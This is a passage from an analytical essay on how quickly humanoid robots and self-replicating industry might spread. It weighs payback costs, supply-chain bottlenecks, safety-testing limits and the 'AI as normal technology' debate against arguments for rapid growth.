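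Davidson and Hadshar, by comparison, assumed a price of $100,000 in their second method for estimating the doubling time. They imagined a humanoid that works day and night and is twice as productive as the average manual worker, who earns about $40,000 a year. Its work would be worth $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. They then raised the estimate to about a year, mainly because new factories would cost money and take time to build. At Unitree's price, the same robot would pay for itself in about five weeks. A robot at that price that did only a tenth of one worker's job would take almost six years to pay for itself, and might wear out first.

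Today's humanoids seem closer to the less productive case. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of those sold in 2025 did no productive work, because research institutions and companies had bought them to generate data for AI models. Carmakers were testing fewer than 100 per plant. The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing* (2026) reports that humanoids still have problems with reliability and dexterity and can't do varied tasks for long without human help. In *China makes AI-powered robots core of national strategy*, the federation expects no mass adoption of humanoids in factories or homes in the near or medium term.

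Better AI could change this faster than you'd expect from the sales figures, because a software update can make existing robots more useful. But an update can't give them stronger fingers or a sense of touch.

### Supply chains

A factory can make robots only as fast as it can get the scarcest essential part. Suppose the supply of a precision gearbox can grow by only 15% a year, because the machine tools that cut its gears are scarce. The supply then doubles every five years. Once the spare gearboxes run out, production of robots that need them can't double any faster, even if every other part is plentiful. Engineers could redesign the robot to avoid the gearbox, and AI could do much of the design work, but someone would still have to make and test the new part.

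Tesla faces this problem with its humanoid, Optimus. Elon Musk has said nearly all its components are new and have no established supply chain, according to the Bulgarian outlet Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026). Chinese companies have an advantage because they can draw on the country's large suppliers of motors, sensors and batteries. China also accounted for 59% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2025.

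This concentration makes the supply vulnerable to politics. In July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission issued a notice to add foreign-made advanced robotic equipment to its list of regulated products, as Global Times' *Unitree set for STAR Market listing on August 19* (2026) reports. Unitree, which earns more than 40% of its revenue abroad, warned investors that US restrictions could reduce its overseas sales. Such rules could slow robot adoption in the United States even as Chinese factories make more robots.

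Supply chains can also expand quickly when demand is strong enough. Davidson and Hadshar expect companies to convert existing factories to robot production before they need to build many new ones. This could allow several fast doublings at the start, but it wouldn't help once the suitable factories had been converted.

### The case for slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the physical economy will change slowly even if AI improves quickly. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread through the economy much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They count electricity as one of these, so a normal technology can still be important. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations then change how they work. Each step takes time, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large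 economic effects to take decades.

Electric power is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained little by switching to electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. They also had to change how they organised, hired and trained workers, which they learned to do by experimenting across many industries.

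Self-driving cars are a more recent example. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and then better software. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in hours. The loop took more than two decades for cars, because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of testing.

The same limit would apply to robots that work near people. A company that wanted 95% confidence that its robots caused less than one serious injury per million hours would need about 3 million hours of operation without such an injury, by the 3/n rule used earlier for box folding. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 12 hours a day would take about eight months to log those hours. Ten robots, a typical number for a carmaker's trial, would take 68 years. But regulators may not allow a large fleet without this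 evidence. Companies can partly avoid this problem by keeping people out of the robots' work area, which is much easier in a factory than in a home.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI may have to learn on the job in each industry, and sometimes in each company. Some knowledge also requires experiments on people, such as drug trials, which society won't and shouldn't let developers expand rapidly. In their newsletter, they argue that self-improving AI wouldn't remove these obstacles, because the obstacles lie outside the AI system. For example, air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of keeping it.

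Robot statistics offer some support for this view. The robotics federation reports that South Korea has 1,066 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, while the world average is 152. If every country matched South Korea, the world would have about seven times as many robots without any new technology. Part of this gap comes from differences in wages and in the goods each country makes, but the gap also shows that a machine can be available for years before most factories find it worth buying.

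### Replies to the case for slow adoption

Electrification may be a poor guide because people had to work out how to use it. An AI that can direct human labour could plan the new factory layout, train the staff and pass on what one company learned to the next, as long as the companies agreed to share it. Companies building new factories also don't have to adapt old buildings. Self-driving cars are a harder example to answer, because more intelligence reduces the number of real-world trials needed but doesn't eliminate them.

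The essay *AI is not normal technology* challenges the reasoning from history. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that a gradual start doesn't make AI like past technologies. This objection is sound, since a process that doubles every year also looks slow while the numbers are small, but it doesn't show that such a process has begun.

Another reply is that competition will make it hard for countries to hold back. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues this in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview with Moorhouse (2026). If one country limits robot factories and another doesn't, the second may soon have far greater economic and military power, which puts pressure on the first to relax its rules.

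Binder also estimates how fast an economy of self-replicating machines could grow, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The estimate therefore covers the whole supply chain, not just robots. Binder finds that if labour were free, the economy could double roughly every year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

This is useful evidence that today's supply chains don't rule out very fast growth. But "if labour were free" assumes that machines can already do all the work, which is what skeptics dispute. Someone who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". They also don't show when machines will be able to do all the work.
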